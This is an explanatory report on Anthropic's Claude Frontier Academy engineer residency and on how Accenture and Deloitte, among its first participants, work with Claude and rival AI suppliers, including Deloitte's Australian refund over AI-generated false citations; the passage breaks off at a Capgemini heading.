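# Consultancies and Banks in the First Claude Frontier Academy Cohorts

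## What the Academy is and how its residency works

Claude Frontier Academy is a training programme that the American AI company Anthropic runs for engineers at other companies. It teaches them to build systems on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and to get those systems working inside large organisations. Anthropic announced it on 2 October 2026, with $100 million in funding and the aim of training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The first participants came from consultancies, banks and a drug maker.

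Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Educative, a seller of programming courses, describes it in a guide for job applicants as an AI safety company and a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In late November, eight weeks after the Academy's launch, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

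Claude is a large language model, software that has learned to read and write prose and computer code from huge amounts of text. Anthropic sells several versions of it and several ways to use them. The product menu on the page of Anthropic's *Tribe AI Q and A*, a customer interview, lists a chat assistant, a coding tool called Claude Code, add-ons for Microsoft's and Google's office software, and a platform on which companies build their own applications. The chat assistant needs little setup, but an application built on the platform needs much more, especially if it is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with limited human direction. An agent that checks insurance claims, for example, has to reach the insurer's records, stay within the permissions that the security staff allow, and hand doubtful cases to a person. The Academy's first programme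 is for the people who build such systems.

### The forward deployed engineer

A builder who works for the supplier is usually called a forward deployed engineer, a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to make the supplier's product work there. Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, first made the job popular by placing engineers with government and military clients, according to *Artificial Intelligencer*, a Reuters newsletter from early 2026. AI companies adopted the role, according to the newsletter, because customers can easily buy access to a powerful model but have difficulty fitting it into their messy corporate systems.

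Liang (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, linked the hiring to the industry's wider shift from building models to putting them to work, and suggested that the next round of competition may depend less on smarter systems than on whether businesses can use them at scale. By the summer of 2026 the large suppliers were spending heavily on deployment. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion piece by Mahesh Kumar, mentions a $1 billion organisation at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that is to place thousands of engineers with customers. Kumar adds that OpenAI set up a separate Deployment Company and agreed to buy a firm called Tomoro. Pay has risen too, and Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, put it above $188,000.

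Consultancies also want forward deployed engineers. In *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, Kanchwala cites figures from the data firm Draup showing that five major consulting firms had 1,404 openings for these engineers in the year to May, while the firms' total job postings fell by roughly 24%. Kanchwala does not name the firms, so they may not be the five consultancies in the Academy.

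Anthropic was late to adopt the title "forward deployed engineer". It called its own engineers in this line of work Applied AI Engineers, which Educative treats as another name for the same job. Anthropic's FAQ for an earlier certification exam then mentioned an upcoming "Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE) Black Belt" certification, with the details still to be settled. The Academy's badge probably grew out of that plan, though the only evidence is the similar names. By October the title had become Frontier Deployed Engineer. The initials are the same, so "FDE" in a news report may mean either the general job or Anthropic's credential. IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with two Anthropic executives, finds little difference in substance between the two roles, since both call for deep technical knowledge of AI and the authority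 to set up new ways of working inside a company.

Although the titles are similar, Palantir's engineers work for Palantir, while engineers who go through the Academy keep working for Accenture or Morgan Stanley, and Anthropic does not pay their salaries.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) presents the programme as a response to a shortage of people who can make AI work inside a real business, and promises to train people to the standard of Anthropic's own engineers. It also calls the Academy the first of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic is investing $100 million, and its announcement sets a goal of 10,000 FDEs by the end of 2027, though Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, gives the figure as "more than 10,000".

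The Academy is meant to expand beyond engineers, and Anthropic expects to add training for executives and for office staff outside engineering. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, described it to the trade magazine CRN as "the home for how the world will learn to work with Claude", including online courses, certifications and hands-on programmes. But he said in the same interview, *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026), that the $100 million goes into the first programme, the FDE Residency. Claude Academy, a separate online learning site that Anthropic opened in September 2026, does not require a nomination from an employer.

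Both customers and partners can send people to the residency. Partners are firms that sell, build or advise on Claude systems for their own clients. Anthropic already trained and supported these firms through the Claude Partner Network, but the residency is also open to companies that only use Claude themselves. Shambhavi, who runs strategy and operations for Anthropic's partnerships, told CRN that small specialist consultancies are welcome as well as global ones. The programme is in what Anthropic calls early access, and companies have to ask their Anthropic account team whether they are eligible, so in practice they need an existing business relationship with Anthropic.

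### From nomination to badge

*Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) gives the fullest account of the residency, drawing on Anthropic's materials and an interview with Shambhavi. The process begins when a company nominates engineers. IT之家 adds that Anthropic then interviews the candidates.

The nominees should be senior software engineers who still write software themselves. Anthropic chooses among them on their grasp of engineering fundamentals, communication skills, experience of building with large language models, and record of helping other people adopt AI, along with other criteria that Millward does not list. They do not need to have built an agent before, although Shambhavi's description of a good FDE puts familiarity with agentic systems first, ahead of problem-solving, communication and solid engineering experience. (Corfield added curiosity.)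 The two lists are compatible if Shambhavi's describes engineers who have completed the residency rather than those entering it. This reading fits Corfield's explanation to CRN that technical and business understanding are prerequisites and that the residency supplies the skills specific to Claude.

This selection process makes the training's effect harder to judge. Senior engineers who already build with language models, help colleagues use them, were nominated by their employers, and passed an Anthropic interview would probably have done well without the course. If badge-holders lead successful projects, the selection process will partly explain their success. A fair test would compare them with equally strong nominees who did not get a place.

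Each nominee must also bring a named Claude project to lead after the classroom stage. Shambhavi told Millward that this requirement came from feedback while Anthropic was designing the programme, and that applying Claude to actual work is "what makes this real". An employer therefore has to choose a piece of work before sending anyone, and presumably somebody with a budget has to want it done. The rule is clear enough for a bank but less so for a consultancy, because Millward speaks of projects at the engineer's own organisation, while a consultancy's engineers spend most of their time on clients' systems. It is not clear from the coverage whether a client's project counts, and the answer matters a good deal to the scheme's value for a consultancy.

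The classroom stage is four days of in-person teaching. For the first three days, participants work through simulated deployments at a fictional large company, under Anthropic engineers and what Millward calls "licensed instructors". Millward does not explain the term, but it suggests outside teachers whom Anthropic has authorised. According to Kanchwala, the simulation covers a deployment from choosing a use case to the security review, in which a company's security staff decide whether a new system is safe to connect.

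On the fourth day, participants take a graded practical on a scenario they have not seen before, which makes it harder to pass by repeating the steps of the previous three days. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, said in a statement that the test assesses an engineer on a simulated deployment rather than on separate technical skills. He was speaking for a participating company in publicity for the launch, so his remark is better evidence of the test's format than of its quality.

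Those who pass get a first credential, which Millward calls "Claude FDE Resident status" and Kanchwala calls the "Claude Resident Engineer badge". Millward's name is safer to use because he had interviewed the people who run the programme and attributes his description to Anthropic, whereas Kanchwala, writing four days later, attributes much of her article to another report. Both agree that the credential marks a pass in the practical and that the holder is a resident, with the main part of the programme still to come.

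That main part lasts 12 weeks. The engineer returns to work and leads the project the employer named from start to finish, using the employer's own data and taking the system through the company's security review. The aim is a production system that real staff or customers depend on, not a trial. Anthropic's engineers support the residents during these weeks. Millward describes this support as cohort-based, which suggests that residents get help as a group rather than from personal tutors. IT之家 mentions continuing guidance from Anthropic mentors. Neither says how many hours of support residents get.

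The residency ends with a second assessment, and those who pass earn the Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. Anthropic was still working out how to assess people when the first cohorts started. Shambhavi told Business Insider, in IT之家's summary, that the assessment would start from what a good FDE looks like and examine how candidates express themselves, solve problems and write code. Corfield has promised that Anthropic's exams will be hard and "tricky to pass". The coverage leaves open whether a project must reach production for its leader to pass. In a large regulated company, a security review may take up much of the 12 weeks through no fault of the engineer, so requiring production would fail some capable people. Without that requirement, some would earn the badge before they had put anything into production.

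Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027. This fits the schedule, since a group that sat its practical in the second week of October 2026 would finish its 12 weeks at the start of January. As of early December 2026, the first residents are still in the middle of their projects, so anything Anthropic or an employer has said about the training's results is a forecast.

Anthropic compares the Academy to the training of doctors, which is where the word "residency" comes from. In a medical residency, someone who already has a medical degree treats real patients under the supervision of experienced physicians. According to Millward, the parallel is that residents learn from practitioners, practise on realistic cases, and receive credentials only after they pass assessments. The methods are similar in that participants are already qualified, learn mostly on live work, and must pass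 an exam before moving from simulated cases to real ones.

The program differs from a medical residency in length, supervision and independence. An American medical residency takes at least three years, against 12 weeks here. The senior doctor who supervises a resident works in the same hospital and is responsible for the patient, whereas Anthropic's engineers advise from outside and the employer carries the risk if the system fails. The bodies that certify doctors are separate from the companies whose drugs and devices doctors choose, but Anthropic sets the standard for an FDE, awards the badge and sells the product. This is normal in the software industry, where Microsoft and Amazon have certified people in their own products for years. The badge is therefore a sign of skill with Claude, but no assurance that the holder would tell an employer when another supplier's model suited the job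 better.

### Who is in the first cohorts

Anthropic names eight companies with engineers in the first cohorts and says there are others. Five are consultancies: Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey. Two are banks, Morgan Stanley in the United States and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The eighth is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. Millward's list leaves out McKinsey, but Anthropic's announcement and Kelly's report both include it, and nothing suggests that McKinsey withdrew.

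Novo Nordisk is the only one of the eight companies from outside consulting and finance. Like the banks, it is a customer whose engineers will build for their own employer. For deployment, a drug maker is much like a bank, since both hold sensitive records and answer to regulators who want to know how decisions were made. As a single company, Novo Nordisk is only modest evidence for Corfield's statement that the programme is for every industry.

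The reports also differ on where the training takes place. On 2 October Millward, citing Anthropic, listed cohorts in San Francisco, New York and London, and on 6 October Kanchwala described them as running in the same three cities. A week later, IT之家 reported that the first classes had started in New York and San Francisco, without mentioning London. London probably did have a cohort, since Anthropic is the source for including it, and the IT之家 article only summarises, in another language, somebody else's interview and does not deny that London had one. London's cohort may have existed only on paper in early October and begun classes later, in which case both accounts would be true.

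The launch coverage also omits cohort sizes, the number of engineers from any of the eight companies, and whether employers pay a fee. It gives no pass rate for the four-day stage, though some participants must have taken the practical by now. Anthropic probably bears most of the direct cost, since IT之家 likens the programme to a fellowship and a $100 million commitment would be a strange way to describe a course that customers pay for. It is unknown how much of that sum is cash and how much is the value Anthropic has put on its own engineers' time.

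### What 10,000 engineers would take

Dividing the published $100 million by 10,000 engineers gives $10,000 each. This assumes that the whole sum goes to the residency, as Corfield said, that Anthropic spends all of it by the end of 2027, and that it meets its target exactly. If the target counts only engineers who earn the badge, and one in five of those who start don't earn it, the money has to cover 12,500 people, or $8,000 each.

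Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) commits an initial $150 million to place 1,000 people early in their careers with American non-profits for a year. That is $150,000 each, 15 times the Academy's figure per person. Salaries explain most of the gap. Each Claude Corps fellow receives $85,000 plus benefits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, while a resident in the Academy stays on the payroll of Accenture or Novo Nordisk.

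The employer also pays, probably more than Anthropic does. If a senior engineer earns roughly $188,000, the figure in Fore's report on forward deployed engineers, four days of class and 12 weeks of project work come to about $46,000 in salary, more than four times Anthropic's $10,000. Not all of that is a training cost, because the employer wanted the project done anyway. At the same salary, $10,000 would cover about 14 working days of one Anthropic engineer's time, with nothing left for rooms, travel or instructors. A resident's project runs for 60 working days, so close individual supervision is hard to fit into that budget, which is one more reason to read "cohort-based" support as help for a group.

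The deadline also makes the target demanding. There are 65 weeks from 2 October 2026 to the end of 2027. A participant needs one week for the classroom stage and 12 for the project, so the last participants have to start by about the beginning of October 2027, which leaves 52 weeks of intake. Reaching 10,000 people would take about 190 starters a week if everyone passed. If only four in five passed, 12,500 people would have to start, or about 240 a week. However, the residency has two tests, and if four in five pass each of them, only 64% of starters earn a badge.

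| Assumption | People who must start | Weeks of intake | Starters a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who starts earns the badge | 10,000 | 52 | about 190 |
| Four in five earn the badge | 12,500 | 52 | about 240 |
| Four in five pass each of the two tests | 15,625 | 52 | about 300 |
| "Trained" means only the four-day stage, and everyone passes | 10,000 | 65 | about 155 |

If 190 people start each week across three cities, each city would take in more than 60 new people every week for a year. About 2,300 residents would be working on their projects at once, all entitled to help from Anthropic's engineers. The target of 10,000 is about seven times the number of openings for forward deployed engineers that Draup counted in a year at the five consulting firms it covered. Anthropic has the means to run a training operation of this size, but hard exams would raise the number of people it has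 to train. Corfield wants both the target number and hard exams. When CRN asked how he had arrived at 10,000, he said the skills were scarce and people needed to be trained in repeated cohorts, but he gave no calculation.

The last row of the table is there because "trained" may not mean "badged". Anthropic's announcement refers to training 10,000 FDEs, which Kanchwala describes as certifying them. The two are the same if an engineer becomes an FDE only by earning the badge, a reading supported by Corfield's comment to CRN that the programme "isn't just do the test and you're an FDE". But if everyone who completes the four days counts as trained, Anthropic could announce that it had met its target while thousands of residents were still working on their projects or had failed the final assessment.

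All four rows are also based on a steady intake from the first week, which is unlikely for a programme in early access. If full intake begins only in January 2027, 39 weeks will remain before the last useful starting date, and about 320 people would have to start each week to reach the second row's 12,500.

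## Accenture: a systems integrator with its own deployed engineers

Accenture alone could fill a large share of the Academy's 10,000 places. In March 2026 the Dublin-based company had more than 786,000 employees, over 85,000 of them AI and data specialists, according to its *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026). Accenture is a systems integrator, a firm that other companies pay to build and connect their software. A bank might hire it to link Claude to a lending system from the 1990s.

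### How Accenture earns money from AI

Accenture earns its revenue from consulting, where it carries out a project and leaves, and from managed services, where it runs part of a client's operations for years. In the quarter to May 2026, consulting brought in $9.3 billion and managed services $9.4 billion, according to Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026). Accenture sells AI work in both forms. It built a system that checks sales leads and writes marketing material for Cox Communications, an American broadband company. It is also combining several business functions into one managed service for the retailer Bath & Body Works, with AI agents doing some of the work.

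More than 60% of Accenture's work in its 2025 financial year was done under fixed-price contracts. On these contracts, Accenture keeps the savings if its team finishes early and bears the extra cost if it finishes late. An engineer who gets a Claude system through a client's security review two weeks sooner therefore saves Accenture money, even if the client pays nothing extra for an engineer with the badge.

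CIO Dive reported that Accenture earned $2.7 billion from generative and agentic AI in the year to August 2025, three times the previous year's figure, and signed new AI contracts worth $5.9 billion. The $2.7 billion was about 4% of its total revenue. It probably understates what AI brings in, because Julie Sweet, the chief executive, says at least half of Accenture's advanced AI projects lead to a data project, in which the company prepares a client's records for use by a model. For the year to August 2026, *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) gives total revenue of $74.2 billion and more than 400 clients starting their first advanced AI work with the company, but no separate figure for AI revenue. Sweet said that AI was "now embedded across all of our work". If so, a separate figure would mean less than it used to, but without one investors lose a simple way to check how fast the AI business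 is growing.

A model supplier has good reason to want Accenture's support, because Accenture's engineers are often present when a client chooses a model. Of Accenture's 200 largest clients, 195 have been with it for more than ten years, and Sweet describes its role as helping them understand "what to deploy and when". An Accenture engineer may also build for several companies in a year, unlike an engineer at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, who builds only for the bank, and will tend to use the tools that worked last time.

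### The agreements with Anthropic

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) dates Accenture and Anthropic's first partnership, on AI for heavily regulated industries, to May 2025. The companies expanded it on 9 December 2025 by forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Accenture forms such a group, with its own staff and sales effort, for each of its most important technology suppliers. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this the company's largest deployment so far. Accenture is therefore a big customer of Anthropic as well as a partner, and its own developers' use of Claude generates revenue before any client's does.

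The two companies also planned a product to help clients' technology chiefs measure their savings from AI coding tools. They planned to jointly fund a Claude Center of Excellence inside Accenture to design new services.

It is unclear how many of the 30,000 have finished their training. By the summer of 2026 Accenture also planned to certify 50,000 people on Claude, the largest pledge listed in Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches 4 Role-Based Certifications And Partners With Pearson On Verified Assessment*. Certification is stricter than training because it requires an exam. Accenture had probably not reached 50,000 by August. Millward reported that Anthropic then counted about 75,000 certified consultants across all its partners, and Accenture would have needed two thirds of them, in a network of nearly 2,000 companies. By October Anthropic had issued more than 175,000 certifications, but that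 total includes people at customers, and one person can hold several. The original goal of training 30,000 people is easier to believe, since more than 400,000 people had completed courses on Anthropic's free training site for partners by the time of the Pulse 2.0 report.

In September 2026, Accenture and Anthropic extended their relationship to safety testing. Staff from Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought earlier that year, will work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). They will test Anthropic's models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture has a conflict of interest because it also earns fees when clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report from Faculty could hurt that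 business. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

Anthropic has also become a possible competitor to Accenture. In May 2026 it announced a services company with investors including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) reported that Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs said the venture would make forward deployed engineers available to companies that cannot afford them or the consultants' fees. A month later Accenture announced Accenture Edge, a business for companies with revenue between $300 million and $3 billion, so the two may bid for some of the same clients. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, presented the venture as an addition, saying demand for Claude was growing faster than any one way of delivering it could handle. That is plausible while skilled engineers are scarce, but Accenture will have more reason to worry if they become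 plentiful.

### The agreements with everyone else

Accenture's deal with Anthropic was its second with a leading AI developer in eight days, as Business Insider pointed out. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) described the first, with OpenAI, as a plan to train hundreds of thousands of Accenture's IT workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. By that description, the OpenAI plan covered several times as many people as the Claude plan, though a course in using a chat assistant can be much shorter than one in building software with a model.

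Google's agreement with Accenture is more like the Academy. In the second half of 2026, Accenture and Google Cloud formed a business group for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building agents. Google will help train up to 1,000 Accenture forward deployed engineers to work in clients' offices, according to The Next Web's *Google and Accenture are putting 1,000 engineers inside client offices*. Accenture already had nearly 50,000 people with Google Cloud skills. It is also a named partner in Microsoft's deployment programme and co-owns Avanade, a consultancy for Microsoft products, with Microsoft.

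In March 2026 Accenture told investors that it expected its bookings from newer AI and data suppliers to more than double over the year. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir among them. By June Accenture's own list had eight names, including Google's Gemini and the French developer Mistral AI. Accenture gave one growth figure for the whole group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from Claude.

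The Next Web argues that Accenture can work with all these rivals because models are "abundant and increasingly interchangeable", while people who can install them in a bank are rare. Google and Anthropic are both helping to train another company's staff, which supports this argument because neither would need to do so if clients could easily put the models to work themselves. Because Accenture works with both companies, an engineer there with a Claude badge may have a colleague with equivalent training in Gemini, and the client's preferences or existing cloud contract may decide which of them gets the project.

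### The engineers Accenture already has

Accenture had forward deployed engineers before the Academy existed. It sometimes calls them "reinvention deployed engineers", "reinvention" being its term for large corporate change. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they would be among the people learning Claude. Accenture's job advert *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes a senior technical specialist who joins a client's account and owns the work from the first discussions to a system in production. Accenture explains the role by citing a gap between what it can build and what it delivers inside clients' systems, which it blames on "a behaviour and capability problem". Another Accenture advert asks for engineers who can work with OpenAI, Anthropic and ServiceNow, a maker of business software, so at least some of these jobs are not tied to one supplier.

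These engineers work at a company that is pressing all its staff to retrain. In September 2025, Sweet told analysts that Accenture would first invest in new skills and then part with people for whom retraining was not "a viable path" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, employees had completed 13 million hours of training in a single quarter, an average of 16 to 17 hours each, and 192,000 had finished a basic course on AI agents that Accenture designed with Stanford University. Use of AI tools now counts in performance reviews. Accenture still plans to hire in 2027, but more slowly, because AI lets it do more work with fewer new people. These pressures give its engineers personal reasons to want a credential that is hard to get.

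Ram Ramalingam gave Accenture's reasons for joining the residency in a statement for the Academy's launch. He leads software and platform engineering, sits on Accenture's Global Management Committee and helps develop its approach to deployed engineering, according to Accenture's *Ram Ramalingam*. He told Millward that Accenture's forward deployed engineers work inside clients' workflows, in teams with other specialists, and turn AI concepts into production-ready systems. He said the residency would "deepen our engineers' Claude expertise" and help Accenture deliver value to clients faster.

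Ramalingam's word "deepen" implies that the engineers he is sending already know Claude, and they already do the job he describes. He gave no number of participants and no target for how much faster projects should go. His emphasis on clients suggests that a consultant's required project can be for a client, though the Academy's rules leave this open. Accenture would gain most from the residency if that is allowed. The client would then be paying for the time of an engineer who is still in training, and would presumably want a say in what Anthropic's advisers see.

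### One project, from contract to Claude bill

Accenture does not name the model behind its Cox project, crediting only "a leading large language model provider". Sweet did not name one either when she described a typical project to the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that The Next Web repeated. But she did outline the steps, and if the model is Claude, it is easy to trace where the money goes.

The client signs a contract with Accenture, probably at a fixed price. It also needs access to Claude, which it can buy from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The client usually pays for this access directly, but in a managed-services contract Accenture might pay for it and include the cost in its fee.

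Accenture then sends a "pod", a small team of engineers, data specialists and people who understand business processes. In Sweet's example, the pod began with invoices. It first mapped who receives an invoice, who compares it with the order and who approves payment. This stage uses little or no Claude. Next, the pod brought together the client's data, which for invoices would mean supplier lists, purchase orders and the accounting system. An engineer might write much of the connecting code with Claude Code, but that usage ends when the pod leaves.

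The pod then built the agent. A typical one would read each invoice, find the matching order, compare prices and quantities, and either prepare the payment or pass the case to a person. The engineer would test it on thousands of old invoices. Every test costs money because AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Once the agent is in production, each new invoice adds to the bill. According to Sweet, the pod took eight to 12 weeks, wrote a plan for expanding the system, and handed the plan to other Accenture staff to carry out.

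The amounts in this table are invented, to show the proportions. They are not Accenture's or Anthropic's prices.

| Illustrative item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture's fee for the pod | 6 people × 10 weeks × $10,000 a week | $600,000, once |
| Claude usage in production | 1 million invoices a year × 40,000 tokens × $3 per million tokens | $120,000 a year |
| Model bill if half the invoices go to a model at a tenth of the price | $60,000 + $6,000 | $66,000 a year |
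| Claude usage from four such systems | 4 × $120,000 | $480,000 a year |

On these numbers, Accenture's fee is five times the client's Claude bill in the first year. But the client pays the fee once and keeps paying for Claude after the engineer leaves. An engineer who completes four such projects in a year leaves behind systems that use $480,000 of Claude annually, compared with an Academy budget of roughly $10,000 per trainee.

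That comparison overstates the value of the training, since most of those systems would have existed without it. If the residency accounted for one system in ten, because the project would otherwise have failed or used another supplier's model, the extra usage would be worth $48,000 a year. If invoice volumes were a tenth as large, it would be worth $4,800, and revenue would take about two years to match the cost of training. Profit would take longer. Anthropic's return therefore depends heavily on how large the resulting systems become. Other Accenture staff, who take over from the pod, do most of the work of enlarging them, and few of those staff are likely to hold the badge.

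Accenture also sells advice on reducing AI bills. Sweet told investors in June that clients were surprised by their spending on tokens, as they had once been by their cloud bills, and that Accenture was building a practice to help them. Part of the work is deciding which model suits which problem. In the table, sending half the invoices to a cheaper model cuts the bill by 45%, and that model may not be Anthropic's. A well-trained Claude engineer will know how to make such savings, so greater skill with Claude does not always lead a client to buy more of it. Anthropic can still earn more if the client responds to the lower cost per invoice by automating its contracts and expense claims too.

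### Whether the residency adds anything

Accenture has many people who have studied Claude, and its forward deployed engineers already work on projects much like the 12-week residency. Sweet's pod lasts almost as long, at eight to 12 weeks, so leading a live project is hardly new to an experienced Accenture engineer. The residency adds contact with Anthropic's engineers, an exam that Accenture does not mark, and the badge.

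Contact with Anthropic's engineers is the most likely source of real improvement, because they have seen Claude fail in many companies and can say which problems recur. But Accenture had other ways to get this knowledge, including the joint Center of Excellence and perhaps Basecamp, a shorter immersive course based on the same engineers' curriculum. About 4,000 people from various companies have completed Basecamp.

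The exam addresses a weakness of mass certification. Corfield, Anthropic's partnerships chief, told Millward that when he hears other companies announce enormous training numbers, he wonders "what are you actually doing?" The same question applies to Anthropic's 175,000 certifications and Accenture's planned 50,000. If the company's problem lies in behaviour and capability, as Accenture wrote in its job advert, more online courses will not help much, but a test that some senior engineers fail might at least show where the problem is.

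The badge should help Accenture win work while few people have one. Once two consultancies each have thousands of certified staff, a client learns little by comparing the totals. But Deloitte and Capgemini also have engineers in the first cohorts, so Accenture will not be the only consultancy with this advantage.

The residency's size also limits its effect on Accenture as a whole. Even if the company supplied 1,000 of the 10,000 engineers, they would be little more than 1% of its AI and data specialists. The effect would be larger if they taught their colleagues, and Anthropic looks for nominees who have helped others adopt AI. The residency probably makes some good engineers better at deploying Claude, but it is much less likely to change how well Accenture delivers AI projects in general. More than 400 clients a year start their first advanced AI work with Accenture, which gives it enough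 projects to test the residency's effect by comparing residents with equally senior colleagues.

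## Deloitte and Capgemini: from mass certification to a small trained group

Deloitte, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm that works in more than 150 countries, offered Claude to its staff a year before any of its engineers entered the residency. In October 2025 it agreed to make Claude available to more than 470,000 people and to certify 15,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*. Deloitte gave its headcount as roughly 460,000 at the time, so the offer covered its entire staff.

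The 470,000 figure covers everyone at Deloitte with access to Claude, including any auditor who has never opened it. Anthropic called the agreement its largest enterprise deployment to date, and two months later Dario Amodei described the Accenture deal in much the same way. Both descriptions can be right only if they are based on different counts, perhaps of people with access at Deloitte and people expected to write code with Claude at Accenture.

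The 15,000 certified staff were to help the rest, at a ratio of about one to 31. Deloitte also planned a Claude Center of Excellence, a group of specialists who would write guidance, share what worked and give technical support to teams trying to get trials into production. It intended to create Claude "personas" for accountants, software developers and other employees, according to Technology Magazine's *Anthropic's Deloitte Deal Signals a New Era of Enterprise IT*. Anthropic and Deloitte also promised clients products with compliance features for banks, hospitals and public services.

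### From access to use

Figures for access and certification are much easier to find than figures for use. In the summer of 2026, Training Industry still listed Deloitte's 15,000 certificates as a commitment, alongside pledges from Accenture, PwC, KPMG, DXC and UST. The six pledges total 150,000 people, but Anthropic had by then certified about 36,000 consultants across all its partners. Most of the pledged certificates had therefore not yet been issued, probably including most of Deloitte's.

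The best guide to daily use is a finding about companies in general, cited by Deloitte, that fewer than 60% of employees with AI tools use them every day. If that holds for Deloitte's own staff, fewer than 282,000 of the 470,000 would use an AI tool on a typical day, and that tool would not always be Claude. Scout, the learning assistant that Deloitte offers its American professionals, runs on Google's AI. Deloitte's research also found that 43% of employees use AI tools their employer has not approved, because they lack guidance. Counting licences can overstate use of the official tool and miss use of others.

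Adoption probably varies by country as well. Deloitte is a network of legally separate national firms that cannot bind one another in dealings with outsiders. The effect of an alliance announced for the whole network still depends on how partners in each country use it.

Deloitte already trained staff in large numbers before the Claude agreement. It put more than 120,000 professionals through its own AI Academy, part of a technology training programme of over $2 billion. Courses on that scale can teach a workforce what a language model is and where it tends to fail. An episode in Australia, which became public while Deloitte was preparing its Claude rollout, suggests that this knowledge helps little when nobody checks the work.

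### The Australian refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned Deloitte's Australian firm to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* explains that the framework is part of a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. CFO Dive put the contract's value at about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025 and described widespread problems with the framework.

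Some of the report's sources did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors*. On 22 August, DEWR sent Deloitte a journalist's list of them. Deloitte had cited two books that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five pages and the other on a sixth, according to letters that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law. Crawford confirmed that she had written neither. A 2012 journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Deloitte got the title of a real article by Terry Carney wrong and cited it to support a point about modular software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte's summary of a Federal Court case also contained mistakes.

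Much of the coverage implies more certainty than there is about which model produced these errors. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code for the review. The tool for that work used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and ran on the department's Microsoft cloud account, according to a disclosure in the corrected report that Accounting Times quotes. Deloitte staff also used generative AI to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations, which Deloitte classed as publishing work. Deloitte acknowledged to Australia's Department of Finance that this had probably contributed to the errors. In the letters, neither side named the model used for those tasks. It may also have been GPT-4o, but the disclosure about the code tool does not establish that, and nothing in the letters connects Claude with the errors.

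RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes Rudge calling the GPT-4o disclosure "a confession, albeit buried in the methodology section". He was right that AI had caused trouble, though the letters suggest that the disclosed use was not the one that caused it.

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Her grounds were that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. She also complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations without telling her department that AI had produced them.

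Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a review of the whole report. Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary and said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department kept the recommendations. Deloitte's claim is plausible for the findings about the IT system, since its team had examined the code. It is less reassuring for the legal argument, because if a conclusion is unaffected when its sources turn out not to exist, those sources never supported it.

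The invented books were easy to catch. Looking up a title in a library catalogue takes perhaps two minutes, so one person could check 200 references in under seven hours, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the nearly A$100,000 refund. The Carney citation would have taken longer because someone had to read the article to see that it was about something else. Checking the court summary required going back to the judgment. A quick check therefore removes the most embarrassing mistakes but can miss those that matter more to the argument.

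The errors also came from work that looked harmless. DEWR assessed a business case before approving AI for the code analysis, but apparently nobody thought formatting footnotes needed the same care. A new policy would probably not have helped, since Deloitte had one and its staff did not follow it. A better safeguard would be software that holds back each citation until it matches a catalogue record and a named person has opened the source. A forward deployed engineer could build that in a few weeks. But the residency would not have reached the people who wrote the Australian report, because it admits senior software engineers, and most of the 470,000 people with access to Claude are not senior software engineers.

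### What Capgemini's clients ask for

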